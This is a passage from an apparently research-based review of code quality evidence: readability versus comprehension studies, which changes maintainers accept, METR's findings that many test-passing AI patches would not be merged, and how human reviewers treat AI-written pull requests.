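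The difference matters a good deal to a team deciding whether to clean up old code. A temporary slowdown may be worth accepting for years of easier changes, but a design that stays harder to follow leaves the team worse off.

### Readable code and understood code

Many studies ask people how readable code is, because ratings are much easier to collect than maintenance times. A well-known model by Buse and Weimer predicts such ratings. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) explains that the model learned from 120 people's judgments of 100 short code snippets. The model uses features such as comments, blank lines, loops, operators and line length, and the most important was the length of the longest line. Almost all of these features are visible at a glance, so the model is close to a direct measure of surface cleanliness.

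Predicting ratings is useful for writing code that people find pleasant to read. It also isn't easy. *Predicting Multiclass Java Code Readability*, a later study, tried 14 machine-learning methods on 200 Java functions, and the best averaged 61.1% accuracy. But people can find code readable without understanding it. Scalabrino and colleagues give the example of a few short lines, with sensible names, that fetch a website's cookies and attach them to a request. A reader who hasn't used the library can't tell whether `getCookie(url)` might return nothing, fail with an error or change something elsewhere in the program. A readability rating mostly reflects what is on the page, while understanding also depends on what the reader already knows.

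To measure understanding, the researchers chose 50 Java methods from ten well-known systems and recruited 63 people, including 38 undergraduates and 13 professional developers. Each participant got up to eight methods, could look up anything in the surrounding code or on the web, and then clicked either "I understood the method" or "I cannot understand the method". Those who claimed to understand it then answered three questions without seeing the method: what a name in it meant, what a method it called did, and why it used an outside library. This produced 444 evaluations.

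One of the scores combines correctness with speed:

$$\text{TAU} = \text{AU}\left(1 - \frac{\text{TNPU}}{\max \text{TNPU}}\right)$$

AU is the share of the three questions the person got right. TNPU is the time they took before saying they understood, and the maximum is the longest time anyone spent on that method. Someone who says they understood after 100 seconds and gets two answers right, when the slowest reader took 400 seconds, scores 0.67 × 0.75, or 0.5.

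People were often wrong about whether they understood the code. They said they understood it in about 69% of evaluations, but in about 20% of all evaluations they said so and then got no more than one question right. So nearly three in ten claims of understanding were mistaken. Reviewers are in much the same position when they decide that a pull request makes sense to them, but nobody tests their understanding afterwards.

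The researchers then compared the scores with 121 metrics of the code, its documentation and the reader's experience. They dropped the metrics that largely duplicated others, which left 73. They measured association with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. None of the 73 metrics had a τ beyond 0.16 in either direction, and 51 had no meaningful relationship with any of the scores.

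The few weak links differ between claimed and actual understanding. The length of the longest line, which mattered most in Buse and Weimer's model, tied for the strongest link with claimed understanding. People were slightly less likely to say they understood code with longer lines (−0.13). The strongest link with correct answers was for a measure of how closely related the wording is in different parts of a method. Contrary to what one would expect, methods with more closely related wording got slightly worse answers (−0.16). Methods with more parameters also got slightly worse answers. Experience with Java had a small positive link with both claimed and actual understanding (0.13 each).

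Combining the metrics helped a little. The best model for predicting whether someone had actually understood a method, defined as getting at least two answers right, was wrong about a third of the time. Predictions of how long a reader would need were off by about two minutes on average, while the average time was only 143 seconds.

Names, comments and layout may still matter despite these results. Each method had only about nine readers, and three questions are a crude test of understanding, so the measurements were noisy and would make real relationships look weaker than they are. Differences between readers also mattered slightly more than differences between methods, and code metrics can't capture differences between readers. The researchers chose only methods of about 30 to 70 lines, which left little room for an effect of size, the best predictor in the code-smell study. These results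 do show that no available formula can replace testing whether people understand the code.

Interviews with five more developers showed the same gap. Four of them failed to understand the hardest method within about five minutes, but one of those four still called it understandable. Their comments also show why code that is easy to understand can be hard to change, and vice versa. One developer thought the repetition in the easiest method made it hard to maintain but not hard to understand. Another said the same method's abstract return type made the system easier to extend but forced a reader to work out what the method might actually return.

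### Marks with some support

Some research does find that better code takes less effort to change. Scalabrino and colleagues cite a study by Chen and others (not the team behind *SWE-CI*) in which six graduate students did 44 maintenance tasks. Tasks took less effort when the code was better structured, better organized and more self-explanatory. This agrees with ordinary clean-code advice, but six students are a very small sample, and self-explanatory code may also do simpler things.

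There is some evidence that documentation helps beginners. Arisholm's series, which included an experiment with 98 students on the delegated coffee machine, concludes that extensive design diagrams make the program easier for novices to deal with. In the interviews, all five developers complained that the hardest method had no comments or internal documentation. Both results concern documentation that explains how a program works, so they don't justify rewarding code just for having more comments, which some versions of the Maintainability Index do.

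Newer evidence links code smells to bugs more clearly than to maintenance effort. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies published between 2010 and 2025, finds that smells in the design of classes are more consistently linked with faults than smells inside single methods. But studies that measured maintenance effort directly still disagree about whether smells affect it after controlling for other factors. A reviewer therefore has some reason to treat a badly designed class as a warning of bugs, but much less reason to expect that removing a smell will make the next change faster.

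The best-supported predictor of effort for professionals is the amount of code they have to deal with, which isn't usually considered a mark of cleanliness. Of the four web systems, the one with the most code took the most time to change, and the one with the least code took the least. A delegated design may help if senior developers will maintain it, but juniors are likely to do better with the logic in one place. Whether the coffee machine's extra classes help therefore depends on who will maintain it, which a reviewer can't tell from the code.

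## Which changes do project maintainers accept?

Most of the comments maintainers make when reviewing other people's code are about how easy it is to read and change. Their decisions to accept or reject the code are only weakly related to the number of flaws that automatic checkers find, although maintainers do reject working code because of its quality.

### What reviewers ask authors to fix

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied nine code reviews at a company that makes engineering-design software and 23 reviews by students. Mäntylä sat in on the company's meetings and recorded them. The researchers called a finding functional if the flaw could make the program fail when it runs. They called it an evolvability defect, roughly a maintainability problem, if it made the code harder to understand or change, more error-prone,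 or less compliant with standards. Leaving out false alarms, 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students' were maintainability problems. They split up like this:

| Type of maintainability problem | Company | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 55% | 44% |
| Names, comments and other documentation | about a third | almost half |
| Layout, such as indentation and blank lines | about 10% | about 10% |

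Structural findings included code in the wrong module, code that never runs, duplicated code, and simpler ways to do the same job. They made up about 42% of all the company's real findings (0.77 × 0.55), while layout made up about 8%. So a formatting tool couldn't have fixed most of what these reviewers found. The students found fewer structural problems, probably because they reviewed small classes whose design the course staff had supplied.

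Developers had already tested their code before the review, which removed many functional bugs and so raised the overall share of maintainability problems. The definition is also broad, since it counts any departure from a coding standard as a maintainability problem, even one that would never slow anyone down.

A comment also doesn't always lead to a fix, so Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, compared the code that developers submitted with the code that reviewers accepted. They looked at more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to do code review and found only two that required review of every change. These were ConQAT, a Java toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, a molecular simulation program written mostly in C.

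The researchers classified more than 1,400 changes made during review, and about three-quarters concerned maintainability. Edits to code comments were the largest category, at about 20% of changes, and renamings made up another 10%. Layout changes were rare in ConQAT because its developers used an automatic formatter. Authors and reviewers dropped fewer than one in ten review suggestions in ConQAT but about a third in GROMACS, so counting suggestions can overstate how much review changes the code.

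Developers who build a tool for measuring code quality may care about quality more than most developers do. But the result fits what Bird and Bacchelli found at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*. Developers there said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, though the reviews were less about defects than they expected.

Linters could catch some of these problems, but probably not most. Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe (2022), in *Concerns identified in code review*, classified the problems that reviewers raised in seven open-source projects. Automatic tools could accurately detect 38% of them, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *What are code reviews really good for?*. A study that measures quality with a linter will therefore miss much of what reviewers object to.

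### Rule violations and the final decision

In *Does code quality affect pull request acceptance?*, Lenarduzzi, Nikkola and colleagues (2021) studied 36,344 pull requests from 28 Java projects. They checked the code with PMD, a Java linter that looks for code smells, likely bugs and style violations, and counted only the problems that each pull request introduced. PMD reported 4.7 million problems. Maintainers accepted 53% of the pull requests.

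The researchers concluded that violations did not affect acceptance at all. Their own counts show a weak link:

| Decision | At least one violation | No violations | Share with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 10,563 | 8,558 | 55% |
| Rejected | 11,228 | 5,528 | 67% |

Maintainers accepted 48% of the pull requests with violations and 61% of those without. The paper gives 0.12 as the result of a chi-squared test, which would mean almost no evidence of a link. But 0.12 is the value of a different statistic, the phi coefficient, which measures the strength of a link on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). If $a$ and $b$ are the two counts in the first row and $c$ and $d$ those in the second, its size is

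$$|\phi| = \frac{|ad-bc|}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} \approx 0.12$$

The chi-squared value is the number of pull requests times $\phi^2$, or about 518. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

Differences between projects, rather than maintainers' reactions to the violations, may explain much of the pooled link between violations and acceptance. The table combines 28 projects with very different acceptance rates, and a project that records few acceptances may also happen to attract pull requests with more violations. The researchers also trained several kinds of machine-learning model to predict each project's decisions from the violations in its pull requests. The average AUC was between 0.50 and 0.51, about the same as guessing.

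The violations are also a poor measure of quality, since a maintainer who cares a great deal about quality could still ignore most of them. Pull requests averaged about 130 violations each, and two-thirds of these came from five of the 253 rules that PMD found broken. Two of the five require variables that never change to be marked `final`, two concern missing or overlong comments, and the fifth discourages code that reaches through one object to use another. PMD's makers recommend choosing a suitable set of rules, but the researchers used all of them.

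The researchers may also have undercounted accepted changes. They counted a pull request as accepted if GitHub marked it as merged or if a commit to the main branch closed it. Some maintainers instead copy a change into the project by hand and close the pull request, which this method would count as a rejection. By this count, Spring Boot, a popular Java framework, accepted only 8% of its pull requests, and Hibernate, Netty and the Spring Framework each accepted about 16%. These four projects supplied almost six in ten of all the recorded rejections. If many of those were really acceptances, the results would understate how much quality affects maintainers' decisions.

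The researchers also read a sample of 1,705 rejected pull requests and found none that maintainers had rejected for quality reasons. They relied on what maintainers wrote, however, and maintainers often write nothing, which makes the finding less decisive. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that most rejected pull requests of that type closed without feedback or because nobody was working on them. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) also reports that maintainers closed most of the pull requests they flagged as AI slop without comment.

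Thirty-six pull requests in the sample were meant to fix problems that a code checker had found, and maintainers accepted 16 of them. When they rejected the other 20, they often replied that the fixes were unnecessary, not useful or only cosmetic, though in five cases they fixed the problems themselves in one combined change. These maintainers, at least, weren't accepting changes just because they made the code look cleaner.

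### Other acceptance studies

Azeem, Shafiq and colleagues (2024), in *Code smells in pull requests*, examined 21,000 pull requests from 25 Java projects for code smells, mainly very long methods and classes with too many responsibilities. They found smells in 37% of accepted pull requests and 44% of rejected ones, a gap of seven percentage points. Lenarduzzi and colleagues reported no effect even though their table shows a larger gap of 12 points, so the two studies conflict less in their data than in how the researchers described it.

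The size of pull requests could explain the seven-point gap. Azeem and colleagues found that smelly pull requests were significantly larger and came from less experienced contributors. Suppose maintainers never notice smells but reject large changes more often. In an invented example, 20% of small changes and 60% of large ones contain smells, and large changes make up 42.5% of accepted pull requests and 60% of rejected ones. Smells would then appear in 37% of accepted pull requests (0.575 × 20% + 0.425 × 60%) and 44% of rejected ones (0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 60%), which matches the real gap.

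*Pull Requests Acceptance* (Kuhejda and Rossi, 2023) examined a broader sample of over 40,000 pull requests from 100 projects in Python, Java, Kotlin, Haskell and C or C++. It found that code quality had little effect on acceptance and that no major flaw reliably predicted the decision. The weak results are therefore unlikely to be specific to Java or PMD. But a factor can matter somewhat and still be nearly useless for predicting individual decisions, especially when many changes fail for unrelated reasons, such as an unwanted feature or an author who stops replying.

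In a survey by Gousios and colleagues, which Lenarduzzi and colleagues summarise, maintainers said code quality was among the most important factors in accepting a change. They meant different things by quality, including whether the code followed the project's conventions, whether it was well documented and who had submitted it. A linter with its standard settings checks only part of this.

The studies of review comments suggest another reason why quality has so little effect on acceptance. A reviewer who dislikes a name or the placement of a function can ask for a revision and then accept it, and the record will only show an accepted pull request. But if researchers measure the final version, accepted changes may look cleaner than rejected ones because reviewers had them cleaned up, even if quality had no effect on the decision.

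In newer data on AI-written changes, maintainers also often accepted code with linter warnings, even when the purpose of the change was to improve the code. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 73.5% of the pull requests in which coding agents restructured Python code. Many of the merged changes introduced new Pylint warnings, often while removing old ones.

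### Working code that reviewers would send back

Researchers can't use pull request records to separate quality from the other reasons for rejecting a change. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has used a more direct method. It took code that AI agents wrote for real projects, ran the projects' tests, and then asked people whether the code was good enough to merge.

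METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, covered 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The original developers took 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the human developer's tests, and passed them in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

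Only four of those 15 solutions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and three broke formatting or similar rules. Two had other quality problems, such as being verbose, brittle or hard to read, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken.

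One of the published examples shows how tidy code can contain a pointless part. The task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji and other compound characters. The agent's version has explanatory comments and a documented helper function, while the human's core function has no comments. But the agent's code also contains this check:

```javascript
count = breaks.length + 1;
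if ( count === 0 ) {
    return '';
}
```

A list can't have a negative length, so `count` is always at least 1 and the check never does anything. It is harmless when the program runs, but a later developer might spend time working out which case it handles.

The August study was small, and METR's staff were judging other people's projects. Both projects have high standards for tests and documentation, so the same code might pass in a less demanding project. The reviewers knew the code was AI-written, which may have affected their judgment.

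### Four maintainers judge patches blind

In March 2026 METR published a larger study that fixed several of these problems. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches (sets of code edits) for their own projects. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to score solutions to 500 real software issues. The patches were written by four versions of Claude, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and by OpenAI's GPT-5.

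The main analysis used only the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. Nobody told them whether a person or an AI had written it. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them.

The researchers used that 68% to adjust for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. The gaps they published imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, on average, and that maintainers would have merged a solution to about 23%. The adjustment divides the maintainers' figure by their acceptance rate for human patches:

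$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{23\%}{0.68} \approx 34\%$$

The adjustment doesn't change the 58% for human patches, because they all pass the tests. The gap is therefore 58 − 34, or about 24 percentage points, compared with 35 without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would send back roughly half of the AI patches that pass.

The adjustment assumes that each good patch has a 68% chance of acceptance and that maintainers never accept a bad one. If they sometimes do, fewer than 34% of the solutions are good enough. The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The published margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, but the gap is substantial across the whole range.

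The maintainers turned down 32% of the human patches, perhaps because maintainers have different tastes or because a project's standards rise over time. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections were probably about finishing touches. When the researchers counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores still fell by about half, so small objections to nearly finished code don't explain the gap.

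### Why they said no

Maintainers could reject a patch for not properly solving the issue, for breaking other code, or for poor quality, which covered wordy code, bad style and failure to follow the project's standards. All three reasons were common enough to matter, so some of the gap comes from bugs that the tests missed and isn't evidence of whether maintainers care how code is written.

But quality did matter separately from passing tests. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of test-passing patches in the study (61, 60 and 63), so a benchmark that only runs tests would show little difference between them. The maintainers, however, found GPT-5's code substantially worse in quality than the Anthropic models' code. The improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was also mostly in quality.

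The quality category mixes surface cleanliness with maintainability. A maintainer might choose it because a variable has an unhelpful name, the patch repeats existing logic, or the patch adds a special case where a general fix belongs. The last two are more likely to cause trouble later, but the published categories don't separate them from the first. The results therefore show that maintainers reject working code for its quality, but not how many of those rejections are about appearance.

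The individual maintainers may also matter a good deal. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, and Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer. But in ConQAT, Beller and colleagues found that who reviewed a piece of code had no significant effect on how many changes it needed. The developers thought this was because they had worked together for years and agreed on how to write code. Reviewers from different projects have had less chance to develop shared standards.

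METR's researchers list several other limits:

- The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work during review. The researchers therefore don't claim that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code.
- The maintainers didn't have the automatic checks they would normally see. The researchers told them that the patches had passed tests and asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI patches.
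- Some maintainers may have recognised the old human patches or guessed from the style that an AI had written others.
- The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the newest model in it dates from 2025.

The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions also seemed to widen by almost ten points a year, but the researchers consider this weak evidence. When they include only models that were the best available at release, the estimate shrinks to about four points a year, with a very large margin of error.

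None of these studies measured whether the accepted code was easier to change later. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite earlier experiments in which developers took about 30% longer to change a badly structured program, so reviewers have some reason to object to poor structure. But those experiments didn't test reviewers' verdicts, and the evidence on code smells in the last section was much weaker. METR's patches would suit a direct test because several models solved the same issues. Researchers could take an accepted and a rejected patch for one issue, both of which pass the tests, and time different developers making the same further change to each. The human patches average only about 17 changed lines, so any difference from a single patch would probably be small, and measuring it might take dozens of patches to the same program.

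### Reviews of newer models

The closest newer test is FrontierCode, a benchmark that measures whether a model's code is good enough to merge. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers helped build it, with about 40 hours of work on each task. They wrote rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria that graders apply to each solution. Cognition reports that even the best models at the time struggled with the benchmark.

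Cognition also reports 81% fewer false positives, where a grader approves bad code, than on the established benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The company sells a coding agent, so an independent repeat would be useful. Rubrics should make grading more consistent than the accept-or-reject decisions in METR's study, but they cover only qualities that somebody thought of in advance, while a maintainer looking at a real patch can object to something nobody expected.

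Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, estimates that about 80% of its incoming pull requests involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he reports that AI fixes used to patch over symptoms or were wrong, but have become roughly right over the past year. This is one person's experience with one project, but it is a reason not to assume that METR's figures for 2025 models still hold.

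Andrew Lamb is less positive about the changes arriving at Apache DataFusion, a database query engine that had about 500 open pull requests by mid-October. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) still sees many AI-written changes that work but solve the wrong problem, or one that no user has. Others fix a symptom but not the cause. Such a patch can have good names, pass every test and satisfy a linter, so only a reviewer who knows what the project needs can see what is wrong with it.

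## How reviewers respond to AI-written changes

Coding agents now write whole pull requests, and by many accounts their code looks polished. If reviewers reward appearance, they will probably approve these changes too easily and miss problems that tidy code can hide. But many reviewers distrust AI-written code, which could make them stricter with it than with code from people. Researchers have looked for both reactions in review comments, experiments with author labels, surveys and project records.

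### Duplicated code and friendly comments

One problem that is easy to overlook is a semantic clone, new code that does the same job as existing code in different words. In this made-up example, the project already has the first function and a pull request adds the second:

```python
def normalize_email(address):
    return address.strip().lower()

def clean_user_email(raw):
    trimmed = raw.strip()
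    return trimmed.lower()
```

If the project later needs to treat addresses differently, a developer may update the original function and miss the new one. The new function is short and well named, so a reviewer who reads only the added lines has no obvious reason to object.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured how closely new code resembles code that a project already has. Clone detectors that match text tend to miss functions like these. The researchers therefore used a language model to turn each function into a vector, a list of numbers that should be similar for functions with similar jobs. They then gave each pull request a Max Redundancy Score:

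$$\text{MRS} = \max_{f\,\in\,\text{new}}\ \max_{g\,\in\,\text{existing}}\ \cos(\mathbf{v}(f), \mathbf{v}(g))$$

Here $\mathbf{v}(f)$ is the vector for function $f$. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and about 0 when they have nothing in common. If a pull request adds two functions whose closest existing matches are 0.35 and 0.82, it scores 0.82. The researchers used the highest similarity because a single bad duplicate can cause trouble later. They used a tool to exclude functions that had only been moved or renamed, and checked ten of the results by hand.

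For 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python framework for building AI agents, the average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, a statistically significant difference. Simpler measures differed little between the two groups. Across a larger set of projects, agents and people added almost the same number of lines on average (23.8 and 23.0), and about 15% of file changes in each group had a non-zero complexity score.

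But both redundancy averages are surprisingly low. The score uses the closest match among the project's existing functions, and two functions in one Python project usually have something in common. An average of 0.153 suggests that many pull requests scored zero, perhaps because they added no functions. The paper doesn't explain how it scores pull requests that add none. If they count as zero, the gap between agents and people could partly reflect how often agents add functions. In an invented example, every pull request that adds a function scores 0.6, whoever wrote it, and all the others score zero. Agents would then average 0.287 if 48% of their pull requests added a function, and people would average 0.153 if 26% did, with no difference in duplication. Adding more functions also raises the score, because each one is another chance of a close match.

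A high score doesn't prove duplication either. In the discount example, the `rate` methods of `BulkRule` and `MemberRule` look almost the same, but neither can replace the other. A project built from many small, similar classes could therefore seem redundant because it follows a pattern. The comparison includes only one project, so the result is a reason to suspect that agents duplicate more code, but not a reliable estimate of how much more.

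The other half of the paper examines how reviewers reacted to 3,858 pull requests from popular Python projects. A language model scored comments written by people for neutral wording and six emotions. Most comments were neutral. Those on agents' pull requests scored higher for neutral wording, joy and sadness, while those on pull requests written by people scored higher for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The paper reports no statistical test of these differences.

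Huang and colleagues conclude that the plausible look of AI code hides its redundancy from reviewers. They didn't test this, because they never compared reviewers' reactions to changes with more and less duplication. The redundancy scores also come from only one of the projects, while the emotion scores come from all of them.

The emotion scores also have problems. The model that produced them learned from general English, so it may misread ordinary technical phrases such as "fatal error" or "kill the process". The researchers left out very long comments, which may contain the most detailed objections. They also left out bots' comments, which would remove an agent's replies but keep a human author's. The comments on people's pull requests may therefore include both sides of an argument.

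A reviewer can be friendly without approving the change. "Thanks, this is great, but please use the helper we already have" is friendly and still asks for the right correction. A reviewer might also give an agent flat instructions, which would count as neutral in tone however bad the code was.

*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) studied agents' pull requests that maintainers had accepted or rejected without discussion. About 37% of these changes raised cyclomatic complexity and only 3% lowered it, but the effect on complexity didn't influence acceptance. Reviewers may be letting complexity build up unnoticed. But most new features need new branches, which raise cyclomatic complexity, so a sensible maintainer wouldn't reject a change for that alone.

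### Changing the label but not the code

METR's review showed that maintainers object to AI-written code even when they aren't told who wrote it. Other researchers have tested the effect of changing only the stated author.

In the largest of these experiments, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, asked 385 participants to review a set of changes. It included a proposed revision, a specific edit that someone offers in response to a reviewer's comment. Sites such as GitHub let developers accept such an edit with one click. Participants saw either simple or complex code, with a label that attributed the revision to a person or an AI. The researchers took account of whether the revision was correct and sorted the decisions into three kinds:

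- appropriate compliance: accepting a correct revision or rejecting an incorrect one
- over-compliance: accepting an incorrect revision
- under-compliance: rejecting a correct revision

Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The difference was significant at the 5% level, but that doesn't mean it was large. There was no good statistical evidence that the label affected decisions or changed the effect of complexity.

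The experiment could still easily have missed a bias of five percentage points for or against AI. If the groups were about equal, roughly 190 people saw each label. Even if all of them had judged incorrect revisions and about half had accepted them, the margin of error on the difference between labels would be about ten percentage points.

Singh and colleagues expected complex code to make reviewers work harder and feel less certain, so that they might fall back on shortcuts or on whatever suggestion was in front of them. The result fits that explanation, though the researchers compared reviewers' decisions, not their reasoning. Difficult code led reviewers astray in this experiment, which complicates the suspicion that neat code fools people. Code that is easier to follow may make review more reliable. Extra layers could make it less reliable if they make the logic harder to trace, as they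 seem to have done for junior developers on the coffee machine, but this experiment tested neither layers nor polish.

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, did find signs of bias against AI. Their participants were 111 master's students and 14 professionals. For each of four real security flaws, participants chose which of two patches was better. Both patches passed the relevant tests. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them choose again. GPT-4o had written one and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. The researchers told some participants that the patch they had chosen was the human one, and others that it was the AI one.

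Some participants switched to the patch labelled as human-written, and some gave its authorship as the reason. Most ignored the authorship labels. The experiment may exaggerate the bias, because asking people to choose again right after naming the authors suggests that authorship should matter. Apart from correctness, participants preferred patches that clearly explained the fix, kept the existing behaviour and looked easy to install. A clear explanation is partly a surface feature, but an accurate one would also help the next person who changes the code.

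*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two smaller experiments. Y. Huang, Leach and others (not the team behind *More Code, Less Reuse*) showed 37 students pull requests with a man, a woman or a machine as the stated author. The students accepted the machine's pull requests slightly less often, but the machine was an automatic repair tool from before modern language models. Tang and others gave 28 people AI-written code to check and repair. Knowing that AI had written the code made participants put more effort into some kinds of checking, and they did better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Tang's participants could not reliably recognise machine-written code without help.

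Labeling code as AI-written can affect how carefully people check it, even if it has little effect on what they accept. For example, a reviewer might spend an extra ten minutes on a change labeled as AI-written, find nothing wrong and approve it.

### What reviewers report about themselves

Reviewers describe themselves as much more cautious than the experiments would suggest. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. The survey asked matching questions about pull requests by people and by AI. For AI-written ones, 64.9% of respondents reported lower initial trust, 24.3% the same and 10.9% higher. Asked directly, 61.1% said they wanted more evidence before approving AI-written changes. The other answers moved in the same direction:

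| Answer | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks the change if part of it stays uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves it and records the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Some reviewers also know about the kind of problem that Huang and colleagues think they miss. When asked an open question about what makes AI-written changes harder to approve, 43 of 225 respondents (about one in five) mentioned needless complexity, duplication or poor maintainability. The question didn't mention duplication, but one respondent wrote that "AI tends to cause a lot of duplication", which is hard to spot from the changed files alone.

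Reviewers' extra caution with AI-written changes seems to go mostly into checking whether the code works. Respondents ranked eight review activities from most time-consuming (1) to least (8). For AI-written changes, running the code moved up from an average rank of 6.0 to 4.9, while design and maintainability moved down from about 4.8 to 5.3. The ranks only show relative time, so reviewers may still spend as long on design as before. If they spend less, distrust of AI could lead them to catch more bugs but miss more code that will be hard to change.

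The survey may exaggerate the contrast because each question about AI came right after the matching question about people, on the same page, which encourages respondents to look for a difference. A second paper on the same 239 people, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reports that AI authorship alone wasn't a reason for rejection. Respondents cared more about whether the change was limited in scope, made sense for the project and came with someone who would take responsibility for it.

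### Why behaviour can look different

In the label experiments, Singh and colleagues changed the label separately from the code, while survey respondents had to think about AI-written changes in general. Those changes may be larger than human-written ones, fit the project less well or come from someone who can't explain them. A reviewer can therefore have good reasons to distrust the average AI-written change and still judge a particular edit on its merits.

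Self-reports also tend to reflect how people think they should behave. A reviewer may intend to block any change they're unsure about, but approve one when 20 other pull requests are waiting. Initial trust is also a reviewer's attitude before reading the code, and seeing tidy code could restore some of the lost trust.

Project records suggest that reviewers pay less attention to agents' pull requests than to people's, but the records are hard to interpret. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers over two and a half million pull requests from 2,860 GitHub projects, each with at least one pull request by an agent and one by a person. Half of the agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. In early 2026, merged pull requests typically took two to three hours to merge if they came from an agent and about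 eight if they came from a person. A quick merge might mean a careless review, but it might also mean that the change was small and safe or that a developer had checked the agent's work before submitting it.

The records don't even settle whether agents' changes get more or less independent review. These are the average shares of a project's pull requests by who took part in the review:

| People in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
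|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who ran the agent counts as the author, someone else reviewed 25.4% of agents' pull requests (4.6 + 20.8) and 48.0% of people's. If the agent counts as the author, the person who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and the agents' figure rises to 65.5%, above people's. Both choices are defensible, but the first seems better for judging maintainability, because someone who asked for a change and wants it finished is less likely to notice that it duplicates a colleague's code.

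Findings on trends over time also conflict. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady 14% for pull requests written by people. Yu and others, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that individual reviewers approved more AI-written changes over time and commented less. These findings could both be right if more changes get a review but each review is more superficial.

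Zhong and others, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code. This is compatible with a large share of agents' pull requests getting no comments, since a project can accept some changes without comment and discuss others at length. Whether a change gets reviewed seems to depend partly on its risk. In projects that merged some changes unreviewed, nobody had reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings and 25% of their bug fixes. The figure for refactorings is worrying because they are usually meant to make code easier to change, and tests can't confirm that they do.

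### Polish and suspicion

Since the records supported opposite conclusions, Agarwal and colleagues turned to what developers write about code review. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, took a random sample of 3,100 relevant ones from 2025 and 2026, and used language models to extract and group the claims in them. They then built a theory by hand from these claims, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

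In the theory, reviewers could react to AI-written changes in two ways. Code that looks clean and idiomatic makes them pay less attention, so they catch fewer problems. One writer warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Suspicion of AI code makes them read more closely, which catches more problems but takes longer. Polish can also reduce that suspicion, while seeing an AI give different answers from one run to the next can increase it. A heavy workload makes reviews shallower whatever the code looks like.

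These are developers' beliefs about review, and the researchers present the theory as untested. Some of the articles come from companies with something to sell, and AI may have written others. The number of posts about reviewers approving polished code shows that the worry is common, but the writers may be repeating each other.

Labels had no average effect in the Singh experiment. Reviewers may have ignored them, or an AI label may have made some reviewers stricter and others more trusting, so that the two reactions cancelled out. The second explanation is possible given that one in ten survey respondents trusted AI-written changes more than changes written by people.

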